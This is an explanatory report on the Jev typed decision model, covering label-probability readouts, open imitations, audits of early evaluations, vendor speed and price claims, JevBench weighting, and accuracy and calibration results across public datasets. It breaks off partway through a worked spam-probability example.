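A developer can get similar output without a decision model by using a label-probability readout, which takes the probabilities a language model assigns to each answer label in a single pass, before it generates any text. For Priya's ticket, the prompt would list the four teams as A, B, C and D and end where the answer should begin. Suppose the language model gives 0.60 to A as the next token, 0.15 to B, 0.04 to C and 0.01 to D, with the remaining 0.20 spread over tokens that are not valid answers. The program ignores that remainder and divides the four probabilities by their sum, 0.80, to get 0.75 for A, 0.19 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.01 for D.

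NOT JEV's *Decision model in your browser* runs this method on the visitor's own computer. Its developers report that Qwen3.5 4B, a small open language model, scored 84.5% on 102 of TypeSafe's public test cases, compared with a published 88.3% for Jev. They warn that the resulting probabilities are not calibrated measures of confidence.

The method has practical drawbacks with commercial models. Denney and DiGiuseppe note that OpenAI returns at most the five most probable tokens at each position for GPT-6 Luna, so some levels of a nine-point scale can end up with no probability, whereas Jev gives a number for every option. OpenAI returns no token probabilities when the model reasons before answering, and Anthropic does not provide them.

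Many of the open systems that imitate Jev are label-probability readouts, with or without extra training. The descriptions in the table come from *Typed Decision Models*, except for the description of Laya's training, which comes from *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*.

| Open model | Built on | Where the probabilities come from | Training for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemIf-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Probabilities of the option letters | None |
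| JevLite | Qwen3-4B | Probabilities of the allowed labels | Cross-entropy and Brier score |
| this-that-model-1.0 | Decoder with 1.88 billion parameters | Probabilities of one-token labels | Cross-entropy and Brier score |
| Visual Jev | Qwen3-VL, 4B or 8B | Probabilities of the option letters | Fine-tuning on correct answers |
| Laya | ModernBERT-large, an encoder | A marker placed at each option | Its own version of RLCD |
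| Open-Jev | DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder | An average over each option's name and definition | Not reported |

Song and colleagues tested twelve imitations and stress that these models share a goal with Jev but do not show how it works internally. The first imitations appeared within days, so the behaviour was evidently not hard to copy.

### Is Jev new?

Soon after the launch, the machine-learning engineer Niels Rogge mocked the excitement in a post that Hume quotes: "12 million views for a JSON classifier? Yeah, we're in a bubble." On a podcast from a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in TypeSafe AI, the company's head, Almeida, said that Jev is definitely a classifier and that classifiers exist to be useful. He thinks it probably outperforms the single-task models that a professional team would have built in 2019.

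Unlike a conventional classifier, Jev lets the caller define the options in each request, accepts many questions in one call, and returns probabilities that a program can use directly. These features are convenient, but *Typed Decision Models* finds earlier examples of the main components. Small encoders could already sort text into categories they had not seen in training, and GPT-3 had popularised choosing among labels by their probabilities. Researchers had also used scoring rules as rewards to train language models to express calibrated confidence.

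The older method can also share one state among many questions, as Visual Jev does while reading ordinary option letters. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes scoring a fixed set of labels and choosing the best as "the same operation" that a typed decision model performs. According to the paper, the typed model differs because its developers built it for this one purpose and trained it to return calibrated probabilities in one pass.

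Hume defends Jev as a replacement for the confidence estimates that language models write in their replies. This argument does not show that Jev is better than reading out label probabilities, which also avoids those estimates. Almeida says competitors cannot copy Jev's reliability by matching benchmark scores. If he is right, Jev's advantage may come more from its data and testing than from a new architecture.

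### The audit of the first 28 papers

Lijuan Tang and Yuemeng Zheng of Northeastern University looked for evidence that the typed readout itself makes a model more accurate. Their *Typed Decision Models* covers 28 papers that appeared between September 19 and 24, 2026, of which 22 evaluate Jev, five build open or alternative models, and one analyses public software projects. Tang and Zheng read every paper in full and recorded its comparisons, statistics and calibration tests. They used language models to help extract the data, then checked the figures behind their findings against the papers.

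They wanted to see a comparison with a label-probability readout, ideally from the same underlying model. Without that comparison, a gain could come from a better network or better training data, and the readout being tested might have contributed nothing. Only 5 of the 26 papers they could classify included such a baseline. In most of the others, the competing language models had to write their answers. TypeSafe's software for comparing Jev with language models likewise has them write their probabilities as text.

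Two of the five papers contain closely matched comparisons. Yu and Yao, the developers of Visual Jev, trained one version with a dedicated decision readout and another with the language model's ordinary output layer, using the same underlying model, data and training budget. Both versions reached a macro accuracy of 0.761 (an average that gives each category equal weight), and the developers dropped the dedicated readout.

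Ren and colleagues, who built JevLite, compared two ways of training a model to detect scam calls. They measured AUROC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen scam call higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. In one training run each, the typed version scored 0.972, and a version trained to write its answer scored 0.950 when evaluated using its label probabilities. Combining three typed runs raised the result to 0.974, but the difference from 0.950 was still not statistically significant. Both versions had a calibration error of 0.050 after temperature scaling.

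The other three papers offer looser support. In one, reading the option probabilities gave the same answer as letting the model write whenever the written answer was valid. In another, a typed interface resisted misleading context no better than a plain label-probability readout. In the third, the open system with the highest median score was a language model with no decision training.

Tang and Zheng conclude that the typed readout has not yet shown an accuracy advantage of its own. All the matched comparisons use open models, because nobody outside TypeSafe can attach a different readout to Jev. Jev could still be better than a language model because of its underlying network, its data or TypeSafe's version of RLCD, and these comparisons would not show it. The papers also cover only nine days of research after the launch.

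Denney and DiGiuseppe later compared Jev's probabilities with label probabilities from language models, although the underlying models differ. Jev's probabilities were better calibrated than GPT-6 Luna's on all eight social-science tasks, but not consistently better than those of Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. On one task, 74% of Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16% of Qwen's. Whether Jev's probabilities are an improvement therefore depends heavily on which language model a developer would otherwise use.

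Tang and Zheng propose an experiment that could separate the causes. Researchers would test open models with similar running costs, each without task training, with ordinary fine-tuning and answers read from label probabilities, and with training aimed at calibrated decisions. If only the last produced a clear gain, the result would support TypeSafe's emphasis on RLCD.

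## TypeSafe's launch tests and the claims on speed and price

The typed readout has not yet shown an accuracy advantage of its own, so Jev's appeal rests largely on speed and price. In the launch post, Almeida gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds, which he says is 40 to 200 times faster than frontier models, the most capable language models available, for similar intelligence on suitable tasks. Input costs $0.042 per million tokens and output is free. TypeSafe's website also advertised that Jev was up to 193.6 times faster and 444.6 times cheaper. *“System one”模型引爆AI圈* (喻, 2026) traces both figures to four workflows designed by the company's own team.

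### Where the headline figures come from

Karo paid $0.000126 for each request with four scoring questions, which matches the listed price for 3,000 tokens. Jev's price advantage depends on the model it is compared with. Botmonster Tech repeats TypeSafe's statement that Jev's input price is 238 times lower than that of Claude Fable 5.1, an expensive Anthropic model. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) compares Jev with OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, which costs $0.05 per million input tokens. Jev's input price is only 16% lower than that, although OpenAI also charges for output.

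The range of 40 to 200 times is harder to trace. Almeida compares Jev's response times with a range of 3 to 329 seconds for frontier models, which he takes from a public benchmark site, but the two sets of times may not be for the same tasks. In a widely quoted demonstration, Jev took 0.114 seconds and the language model took 8.566, a ratio of 75, which is within the range of 40 to 200. Jev cost $0.000081 for about 1,900 tokens, and the language model cost 171 times as much.

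The workflow results are more informative about the two largest figures. Botmonster Tech reproduces TypeSafe's averages over the four workflows, which include customer service and invoice processing. The last two columns of the table here show each model's time and cost divided by Jev's. These ratios are approximate because TypeSafe rounded Jev's values to 0.4 seconds and $0.0004.

| Model | "Accuracy" | Cost per case | Time per case | Jev faster by | Jev cheaper by |
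|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol (OpenAI) | 74.1% | $0.0836 | 23.3 s | 58 times | 209 times |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 73.1% | $0.1761 | 37.8 s | 95 times | 440 times |
| Terra (OpenAI) | 67.9% | $0.0304 | 10.1 s | 25 times | 76 times |
| Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 67.8% | $0.1174 | 78.1 s | 195 times | 294 times |
| Jev | 67.8% | $0.0004 | 0.4 s | – | – |
| Luna (OpenAI) | 66.8% | $0.0033 | 12.9 s | 32 times | 8 times |
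| Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 53.6% | $0.0195 | 12.5 s | 31 times | 49 times |

Allowing for rounding, 193.6 matches only Sonnet 5's time and 444.6 matches only Opus 5's cost, so the headline uses the slowest competitor for speed and the most expensive one for price. Luna is a tougher comparison on price, since it came within a point of Jev's accuracy score at eight times the cost.

TypeSafe says these gains are at the high end of what it expects in practice, according to Ibryam's *Jev and LLMs* (2026). It also concedes that tests designed in-house may be biased, 喻 reports.

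### What the accuracy scores measure

The percentages in the table measure agreement with other models. No person labelled the cases, and TypeSafe used the average answer of two frontier models as the reference for each one. *The Thirty-Cent Judge* (paddo, 2026) identifies them as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Both ran at high thinking settings, which let them reason at length before answering.

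Such a test is useful to a developer who already trusts the two reference models and wants a cheaper substitute. Jev's 67.8% agreement means that switching could change about a third of the answers. The substitution works better for customer service, where Jev had the second-highest agreement at 76.0%, than for invoice processing, where it scored 61.8% and Sol scored 79.1%. Invoices involve numerical work, which TypeSafe lists among Jev's weaknesses.

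The test does not measure how often Jev is right. Suppose the reference is wrong in 10 of 100 yes-or-no cases and Jev agrees with it in 68. Jev is right in only 58 cases if it shares all 10 errors, and in 78 if it disagrees with the reference on all 10, because one of the two answers must be correct. Sol's six-point lead over Jev could therefore shrink, grow or reverse if people labelled the cases.

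The choice of reference may also favour the six competitors, which all come from OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies that made the reference models. Models from the same developer may share training data and make similar judgments, and any mistake a competitor shares with the reference counts as a correct answer. The published percentages do not show how large any such effect is.

TypeSafe published no results on public benchmarks with human labels at launch. paddo also points out that the company released no calibration curve, a plot of stated probabilities against how often the answers were right. The launch tests therefore provided no public evidence for the company's central claim about probabilities.

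### Speed and cost in outside tests

Independent measurements mostly support the response times. *Typed Decision Models* found that most of the medians for single requests in the first 28 papers were between about 0.15 and 0.45 seconds. Jevals measured medians of 0.44 to 0.48 seconds on its own tests. Long inputs can take longer, and the median in a study of contracts was 1.24 seconds.

Response time also depends on the user's distance from TypeSafe's servers. Almeida says TypeSafe generally ran its published tests from laptops on the US West Coast, where it also hosts the service. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class decision models* (2026) reports a median of 0.65 seconds for requests from a server in Germany, above the advertised maximum.

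At launch, Jev had a limit of 1,200 requests a minute, according to Botmonster Tech, and TypeSafe said the limit could change without notice. At that rate, a program sending one document per request would need almost 14 hours to process a million documents, however quickly Jev answered each one.

The advantage over language models varies far more than Jev's own speed. The table gives some of the comparisons collected in *Typed Decision Models*.

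| Task | Compared with | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging model answers | GPT-6 Astra | 0.15 s against 1.89 s | 0.36% of the other model's fee |
| Choices in scientific work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 s against 1.39 s | About 50 times cheaper |
| Grading against written criteria | Three fast, low-cost language models | 30 to 220 times faster | 29 to 325 times cheaper |
| Managing edge services | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16–27% less time | 69–73% cheaper |
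| Managing services on 6G networks | DeepSeek | 22% less time | 1.7 times dearer |
| Managing services on 6G networks | Gemini | 62% less time | 4.6 times cheaper |

The grading study shows that Jev can be about 200 times faster outside TypeSafe's tests. Another study, which used Jev to simulate how groups of people would respond, found it 312 to 455 times cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. But the speed advantage depends heavily on the workload. Jev was about four times faster than GPT-5.6 Sol on the scientific choices and 58 times faster than Sol in TypeSafe's workflows, although the versions may differ.

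Much of this variation can come from the amount of text the language model writes. A model might charge $0.20 per million input tokens, the lowest price in Almeida's comparison, and $1 per million output tokens. A ten-token answer to a 1,000-token input would then cost $0.00021, or five times Jev's $0.000042. If the model first wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning for the same task and input, the cost would rise to about $0.0022, or 52 times Jev's.

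Jevals found relatively small gaps between Jev and six language models. The language models had median times of 0.53 to 2.21 seconds, and the slowest took about five times as long as Jev. For the support ticket from Priya N., Gemini 3.8 Flash took 1.38 seconds and Jev took 0.45. The language models cost between $0.023 and $1.50 per 1,000 decisions and Jev between $0.029 and $0.043, so the cheapest language model cost less than Jev.

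The two network studies in the table came from the same research group. Both used models to interpret requests for services on edge networks, which run software on machines close to its users. In the first study, Jev got every field right in 212 to 214 of 216 requests, and DeepSeek in 215 or 216. Jev was faster, but the median gap between paired requests fell below a millisecond when the researchers added a cache, which stores answers and returns them when the same request arrives again. This would be expected if most requests are repeats, because the typical request then reaches neither model.

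In the second study, Jev and DeepSeek both passed all 63 checks, but Jev cost 1.7 times as much per call, the opposite of the first result. Redesigning the system affected task completion more than the choice of model did. Caching interpretations and using a conventional numerical program to decide where each service should run raised the share of tasks completed with Jev from 43% to 96%, while the gap between models was only 3.5 to 8.4 percentage points. Developers with many repeated requests may therefore gain more from a cache than from switching to Jev.

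Few papers let readers check for this. *Typed Decision Models* found that only 3 of the 20 papers it could assess on this point reported response times both with and without caching. Seven papers that evaluated a model reported no response times.

### JevBench and its weighting

JevBench combines speed, cost, accuracy and calibration in one score. Benchmark Heaven, a site that compares AI models, built and runs the benchmark. Version 1.2 covers 21 systems and 534 decisions, and the site published the results on September 20.

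The site calls its accuracy measure "Intelligence". It divides the decisions into four groups and gives each a fixed weight. Jev scored 100% on the easy group, 99.0% on the standard group, 94.5% on judging answers and 74.1% on the hard group. Its Intelligence score is therefore:

0.14 × 100 + 0.28 × 99.0 + 0.28 × 94.5 + 0.30 × 74.1 = 90.4

The overall score is the geometric mean of Intelligence, Calibration, Speed and Cost, each on a scale from 0 to 100. To calculate it, the site multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root:

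(90.4 × 82.7 × 83.3 × 52.0)^(1/4) = 75.4

An ordinary average would give Jev 77.1. The geometric mean is lower because it penalises uneven results.

| Rank | System | Intelligence | Calibration | Speed | Cost | Overall | Price per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jev 1.13.0 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 52 | 75.4 | $0.040 |
| 2 | SemIf | 86 | 73 | 84 | 59 | 74.7 | About $0.022, estimated |
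| 3 | djev | 88 | 65 | 91 | 58 | 74.3 | $0.026, announced |
| 11 | GPT-5.6 Luna, low reasoning | 97 | 90 | 78 | 28 | 66.2 | $0.242 |
| 15 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96 | 97 | 72 | 17 | 57.8 | $0.594 |

GPT-5.6 Luna is more accurate and better calibrated than Jev but ranks eleventh, mainly because it costs six times as much. If the ranking left out cost and weighted the other three axes equally, Luna and DeepSeek would both score about 88 and Jev about 85. A company making a few thousand important decisions a month might reasonably prefer that ranking, since those decisions would cost only about a dollar with Luna.

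Calibration is just as important to Jev's lead over the open imitations. Benchmark Heaven also offers a view that leaves out Calibration and weights Intelligence, Speed and Cost equally. Based on the published axis scores, djev, a competing decision model from Maisa, would score about 77 in that view and SemIf about 75, ahead of Jev at 73. Jev comes first in the official ranking because it is better calibrated than these cheaper systems and cheaper than the more accurate language models.

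Jev's lead over SemIf is too small to be meaningful. SemIf would tie if its cost score, which is based on an estimated price, rose from 59 to about 61. The site also doubles the measured response times of self-hosted and demonstration systems to approximate a busy service, an adjustment the site describes as an assumption.

Price strongly affects the result. The fast service from classifier.dev runs Jev itself, yet scores 84.8. Benchmark Heaven left it unranked to avoid listing the same model twice. The service's cost score is 84, compared with Jev's 52, because Benchmark Heaven assumes that a customer on the $20 monthly plan uses the full allowance of 200,000 decisions a day. That works out to $0.0033 per 1,000 decisions, about a twelfth of what TypeSafe charges.

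### Whether the price covers TypeSafe's costs

In the launch post, Almeida concedes that the company "can't prove" Jev's low price "isn't subsidized". He says only time can show whether the price is sustainable, though he expects it to fall.

TypeSafe later said that Jev makes a profit after operating costs. That would mean the price is more than an introductory offer, but it depends on which costs the company counts. A service can earn more than it spends on servers and still lose money after research, training and salaries.

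JevBench estimates the price of running SemIf, which has about four billion parameters, at roughly half of Jev's price. If Jev needs a similar amount of computation, TypeSafe could charge $0.042 and still make a profit on each request. But TypeSafe says Jev is not small, so its costs could be much higher.

TypeSafe could also afford a subsidy for a long time. The title of one of 杨's articles puts Jev's volume at a trillion tokens a day. At the list price, that would bring in $42,000 a day, or about $15 million a year, compared with the $870 million the company raised in October. In its funding announcement, *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026), the company says it has saved customers "millions of dollars in production". Customers would save that money whether revenue or investors' money paid for the servers.

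## Accuracy on 37 public datasets: the Bonn study

TypeSafe's launch tests measured how often Jev agreed with two frontier models, not how often it was right. In September 2026, Deußer and colleagues in Bonn, Germany, sent version 1.13.0 346,009 requests and checked its responses against the published answers to 37 public datasets.

The researchers wrote one template per dataset, tried it on 20 examples from outside the test data, and then left it unchanged. The requests contained no solved examples, so the scores measure what Jev can do from a task description alone. The main run took five and a quarter hours and cost $9.15, with a mean response time of 0.36 seconds.

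Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's smaller Gemma-4-E4B, both open language models, answered the same requests. The researchers took each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible labels, so the comparison shows how close a developer could get to Jev's accuracy with a free model. This method doesn't let Qwen reason before answering, and the researchers expect that it would score higher, at a higher cost, if it could.

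The choice of template can change a score by several points. Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs*, later ran Jev on five of the same benchmarks. Their MMLU and WinoGrande scores were within half a point of the Bonn figures. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, Jev scored 89.3% in their test and 95.5% in the Bonn study. They think the different template is the most likely reason.

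### Strong and weak results

The table gives some of the scores. Most are percentages of correct answers, but the two legal datasets use F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model finds rare cases.

| Dataset | Task | Jev | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science questions | 98.8% | 98.0% | 93.2% |
| IMDB | Is a film review positive or negative? | 96.5% | 96.5% | 95.6% |
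| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 91.8% | 81.7% | 67.4% |
| WinoGrande | What does an ambiguous word refer to? | 91.4% | 76.3% | 61.6% |
| CLINC150 | Sort a request into one of 151 categories | 89.5% | 88.8% | 68.3% |
| Belebele | Reading comprehension in 122 language varieties | 86.7% | 77.8% | 68.4% |
| Prompt Injections | Detect attempts to hijack an AI system | 74.1% | 76.7% | 66.4% |
| Emotion | Pick one of six emotions | 58.5% | 57.1% | 56.9% |
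| UNFAIR-ToS | Find unfair clauses in terms of service | 0.499 | 0.582 | 0.302 |
| AGB-DE | Find void clauses in German consumer contracts | 0.204 | 0.000 | 0.066 |

Jev did best on short texts in widely spoken languages when the general sense was enough to decide. On ARC-Easy, the easier part of the science questions, it scored 99.3%. CLINC150 is a harder test of the same ability because one Choice has 151 options, including one for requests that fit none of the other 150. Jev picked that option for 77.6% of the requests that belonged there and put the rest in a wrong category. When it did pick the option, it was right 94.1% of the time, so an "other" option is worth including even though Jev misses some of the requests that belong in it.

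The 58.5% on Emotion may understate the accuracy of all three models, because the dataset's creators took its labels from hashtags, which don't reliably show what a message expresses. Other datasets may have bad labels too. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified 93 test items, most of them customer messages to a bank, on which Qwen usually disagreed with the official answer even after reasoning at length. Jev also disagreed with the official answer on 76 of them, and on 68 of those it gave the same answer as Qwen. The researchers concluded that the labels were disputed, but the two models could also have made the same mistakes.

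The German contract clauses are hard for a different reason: deciding whether a clause is void takes legal knowledge. Only 4.9% of the 755 clauses were void, so a model could be 95% accurate by approving everything. F1 avoids this problem by ignoring the clauses that a model correctly leaves alone:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Flagging every clause would give an F1 of about 0.09. Jev scored 0.204, which is better but still far too low for it to be used without a lawyer.

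Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 datasets and lower on nine, with a tie on IMDB. Deußer and colleagues calculated a 95% interval for each score by repeatedly resampling the examples. The two models' intervals were separate for 11 of Jev's leads and for none of Qwen's. This is a strict test, so some of Jev's other 16 leads may also be real, but a few are tiny. Jev scored higher than Gemma on all 37 datasets, and the intervals were separate on 31 of them.

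### What a threshold can change

Some of Jev's poor scores come from the 0.5 threshold that the researchers applied to yes-or-no questions. On the prompt-injection dataset of 116 messages, Jev raised no false alarms but missed 30 of the 60 attacks, which gave it perfect precision, 50% recall and 74.1% accuracy. Yet when the researchers compared attacks with harmless messages, Jev gave the attack the higher probability about 98% of the time. The attacks it missed had probabilities below 0.5, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them.

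On UNFAIR-ToS, Jev had the opposite problem and answered yes far too often. For each passage, it answered eight Nouls, one for each type of unfair clause. The researchers tried every threshold in steps of 0.01 on 1,000 training examples, kept the best one for each type and applied it to the test data. This raised the micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all eight types, from 0.50 to 0.75 without changing Jev's probabilities.

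A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose 20 of 1,000 passages contain a certain kind of clause. At a threshold of 0.5, the program finds all 20 but also flags 40 harmless passages, so F1 is 40 ÷ (40 + 40) = 0.50. At 0.85, it misses three of the 20 but flags only eight harmless passages, so F1 rises to 34 ÷ (34 + 8 + 3), or about 0.76.

Deußer and colleagues attribute the excess of yes answers to Jev answering each question in isolation. GoEmotions, another dataset of this type, has 28 Nouls per message, one for each emotion. Usually only one or two apply, but strong evidence for "anger" doesn't lower the probability of "joy". Across all requests with many labels, the average probability of yes was 0.209, while the labels applied only 4.1% of the time. At those averages, the probabilities for 28 labels would add up to almost six, when only about one label applies.

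Isolation is only part of the explanation, because a model could answer each question separately and still be calibrated if it gave rare labels suitably low probabilities. These requests don't indicate how rare a label is in the developer's data. A tuned threshold supplies that information. For the 28 emotions, the median tuned threshold was 0.86.

Tuning the threshold does not help when a model ranks the examples poorly. For the German clauses, 0.5 was already the best threshold on the training sample. Tuning helped the open models about as much as it helped Jev. It raised Qwen's score on UNFAIR-ToS from 0.58 to 0.76, just above Jev's.

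### Calibration by question type

The calibration results show the same split between question types. The table gives the expected calibration error over all answers of each type, so lower is better.

| Question type | Jev | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| One Noul per request | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| One Noul per label, many labels | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

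Three large datasets supply 63% of the answers behind Jev's apparently excellent Choice figure. If each of the 22 Choice datasets counts equally, Jev's average error is 0.061 and Qwen's is about 0.068. Across all 33 datasets with a Choice or a Noul, the averages are 0.074 for Jev and 0.075 for Qwen. Qwen had no special training for calibrated decisions, so these averages are weak evidence that RLCD puts Jev ahead of a good open model.

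Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 Choice datasets, meaning its average top probability was higher than its accuracy. The largest error was 0.279, on Emotion, though wrong labels in that dataset would make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Jev's probabilities for single Nouls were slightly too low, averaging 0.465 although the answer was yes 51.8% of the time. Moving every threshold in the same direction would therefore fix one type of question and make the other worse.

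Jev's confidence was more consistently useful for deciding which answers to accept. When the researchers kept only the most confident half of its answers, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 96.3% on Banking77, a set of bank customers' messages, and from 73.9% to 86.9% on ANLI, a set of deliberately tricky inference problems. Qwen's most confident halves scored 94.5% on Banking77 and 88.0% on ANLI, so an open model can also be used this way. These figures may not carry over to a company's own data.

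### Languages

Jev's accuracy stays high in many languages besides English. On Belebele, it scored 97.2% in English, and its median score across all 122 language varieties was 91.1%. But it scored below 70% in ten varieties, including Nigerian Fulfulde at 37.4%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Two other datasets had the same pattern. In SIB-200, where the task is to identify a sentence's topic, Jev's accuracy ranged from about 92% in its best languages to 19.6% for Santali in the Ol Chiki script. Guessing among the seven topics would give 14%. In AfriXNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Jev scored 90.5% in English but between 33.8% and 70.3% in 16 African languages. The lower end of that range is no better than chance. Unfamiliar scripts explain only part of the problem, because several of the languages with the lowest scores use the Latin alphabet.

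The average for a multilingual dataset can hide such failures. A company that handles support tickets in ten European languages might notice no problem, while one operating in West Africa could be routing some tickets almost at random. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) found that Jev accepts wrong answers more often in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, than in English.

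Version 1.14.0 scored only slightly higher than version 1.13.0 in Arabic, averaging 69.24 compared with 68.77 in *Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (2026).

### The MMLU puzzle

Deußer and colleagues expected Jev to struggle with exam subjects that require calculation because of its documented weakness in arithmetic. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, it scored lower in those subjects (81.4%) than in the rest (84.9%). On MMLU, it scored higher on the calculation-heavy questions (94.3%) than on the others (91.3%). It scored 96.0% in abstract algebra and 99.0% in college physics.

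The calculation-heavy questions are not easy, since Qwen scored 74.7% on them and 83.0% on the rest, and Gemma's gap was larger. This left the suspicion that Jev had been trained on MMLU questions. The test has been public for years, and many models' training data probably includes some of it.

The researchers ran two tests. In the first, they moved every answer to a different letter, so a model that had memorised only the correct letters would fail. Jev's accuracy stayed at 94.3%. In the second, they removed the question and left only the subject and the four answers. If Jev had learned to recognise the right answer from the options alone, it would still have done well, but its accuracy fell to 31.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

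Neither probe rules out memorised question-answer pairs. A model that had learned to answer a certain question with "42" would pick "42" whichever letter it was listed under, and would do badly if the question were removed. The researchers say changing the numbers in the problems would show whether this happened, but they have not done it. They consider exposure to the test questions the most plausible explanation.

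Later results make it less likely that Jev is simply good at calculation. Li and colleagues got almost the same MMLU score, 91.3%, but only 75.0% on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. All 19 language models they compared with Jev did better on MathQA, including Mistral-7B, a small model that trailed Jev by at least 13 points on every other benchmark. However, MathQA has been public since 2019, so exposure during training can explain the difference only if Jev's training included more of MMLU than of MathQA.

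Jev also scored 95.0% in the Bonn study on MMLU-Redux, a subset of MMLU with corrected answers. This is evidence against Jev having memorised the original answer key, because a model that had learned the key's mistakes should have lost points. Jev could still have learned the questions with the right answers. TypeSafe says Jev's training data is synthetic, but a language model that had seen MMLU could have reproduced MMLU questions while generating that data.

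### Decisions that depend on earlier steps

Deußer and colleagues also tested Jev on tasks that require a sequence of actions. At each step, a program sent Jev the current situation and a Choice listing the legal moves, then carried out the move Jev rated most probable. The table gives the share of tasks completed. The reference players are programs written for each game, and in TextWorld and BabyAI-Text they have information that the models lack.

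| Environment | Task | Jev | Qwen | Gemma | Reference player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores described in text | 35.1% | 54.5% | 6.7% | 90.3% |
| TextWorld | Text adventure games | 42.2% | 51.1% | 12.2% | 100% |
| BabyAI-Text | Following instructions on a grid | 20.8% | 16.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| FrozenLake | Crossing slippery ice with holes in it | 13.4% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 74.8% |

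Many of Jev's failures were loops. In ALFWorld, 44.7% of its steps repeated one of the previous two steps and got the same result. In 21 of the 134 games, it chose the same useless action at least ten times in a row, even though every request contained the full history. In BabyAI-Text, 96% of its forward moves after the first step ran into a wall or an object.

In FrozenLake, a move can slip sideways, so the safest route often runs along a wall, away from the goal. Jev moved right or down, towards the goal, in all but two of its 4,354 decisions, although left or up would have been better about half the time. Random moves would have won 6.6% of the games.

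The researchers then gave Jev 500 fixed positions from the game and varied the request. Explaining the safe strategy in words raised the share of best moves only from 32.0% to 37.0%. Using ordinary code to work out where each move could land, and listing the results in the request, raised it to 62.4%. In blackjack, where the visible cards are enough to determine the best move, Jev chose correctly 90.0% of the time without such help.

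Yang and colleagues isolated Jev's difficulty with records in a controlled experiment. They gave it a log of several people joining and leaving projects. In logs of up to 20,000 tokens, Jev reported without error what one person did on a given day. When they asked which projects that person belonged to after 16 changes, accuracy fell to between 53% and 80%, depending on the length of the log. Accuracy returned to 100% when they removed the other people's entries, so Jev could combine 16 changes, but similar records about other people interfered.

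A program can track the current state itself and include a summary in the request. With a correct summary, Jev answered every question correctly. But when the researchers left the latest change out of the summary, Jev usually followed it anyway, even though the log contradicted it. Its probabilities were almost no help in spotting those errors, so the program has to keep the summary accurate.

The limit also affects single decisions. On 738 items from existing benchmarks, Jev correctly answered 97.5% of those that Qwen could solve in one pass and 74% of the rest.

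### Stronger models and near-perfect scores

Several early studies found that Jev matched much stronger models. *Typed Decision Models* points out that many of these ties come from tests on which nearly every good model scores close to perfect. In one such test, Jev and five language model configurations all scored 100 out of 100 on 20 scientific choices, each repeated five times.

A model can get a perfect score on a small test and still have a substantial error rate. If its error rate is e, its chance of getting all n independent questions right is (1 − e)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score. That limit is 4.6% for the 63 checks in the 6G network study that Jev and DeepSeek both passed, and about 14% for a test of 20 questions. Repeating the same questions adds little evidence, since a model tends to give the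 same answers again.

Easy questions cannot separate good models, and adding more of them would not help. Li and colleagues report that Jev, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the much older GPT-4o all scored between 96% and 98% on ARC-Challenge, the harder set of school science questions. On graduate-level science questions, Jev scored 74.2%, Gemini 95.3% and GPT-4o 49.9%. Some of the language models' scores come from other publications, so the comparison is rough, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much.

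*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a more useful comparison, using contracts. Its dataset, ContractNLI, pairs each of 123 contracts with 17 statements. A model decides whether the contract supports each statement, contradicts it or does not mention it.

| Model | Accuracy | 95% interval | Cost per contract | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 77.4% | 76.0–78.8% | $0.00023 | 1.24 s |
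| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.5% | 81.1–84.0% | $0.00135 | 1.60 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.2% | 81.7–84.8% | $0.00847 | 3.73 s |

All seven language models that the researchers reached through online services scored higher than Jev. Gemini 3.1 Pro made about one more correct judgment per contract than Jev, at 37 times the cost. Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved most of that gain for an extra tenth of a cent per contract. Jev's low price is a weak reason to choose it for legal work, where one missed obligation could cost far more than that.

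Asking Jev again doesn't help much either. Zhang and colleagues chose one statement from each of 93 contracts and asked Jev to judge each statement twelve times, with small changes to the rest of the request. Jev gave the same answer every time for 84 statements, but 17 of those answers were wrong. In 13 of the 17, Jev chose "supports" or "contradicts" although the contract did not settle the point.

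## Whether Jev's probabilities can be trusted: bank messages and crash reports

Jev's probabilities were well calibrated on some public datasets and badly calibrated on others. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that even a good result on someone else's data would not show that Jev is well calibrated on a company's own data, because calibration depends on both the model and the data. If two companies define spam the same way and send Jev the same message, Jev will return the same probability to both, even if spam is common in one company's mail and rare in the other's.

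### How the share of spam changes the right probability

Suppose the first company gets 2,000 messages and half are spam. Jev gives a spam probability of 0.70 to 70 of the spam messages and 30 of the legitimate ones. That probability is exactly right, because 70 of those 100 messages are spam.

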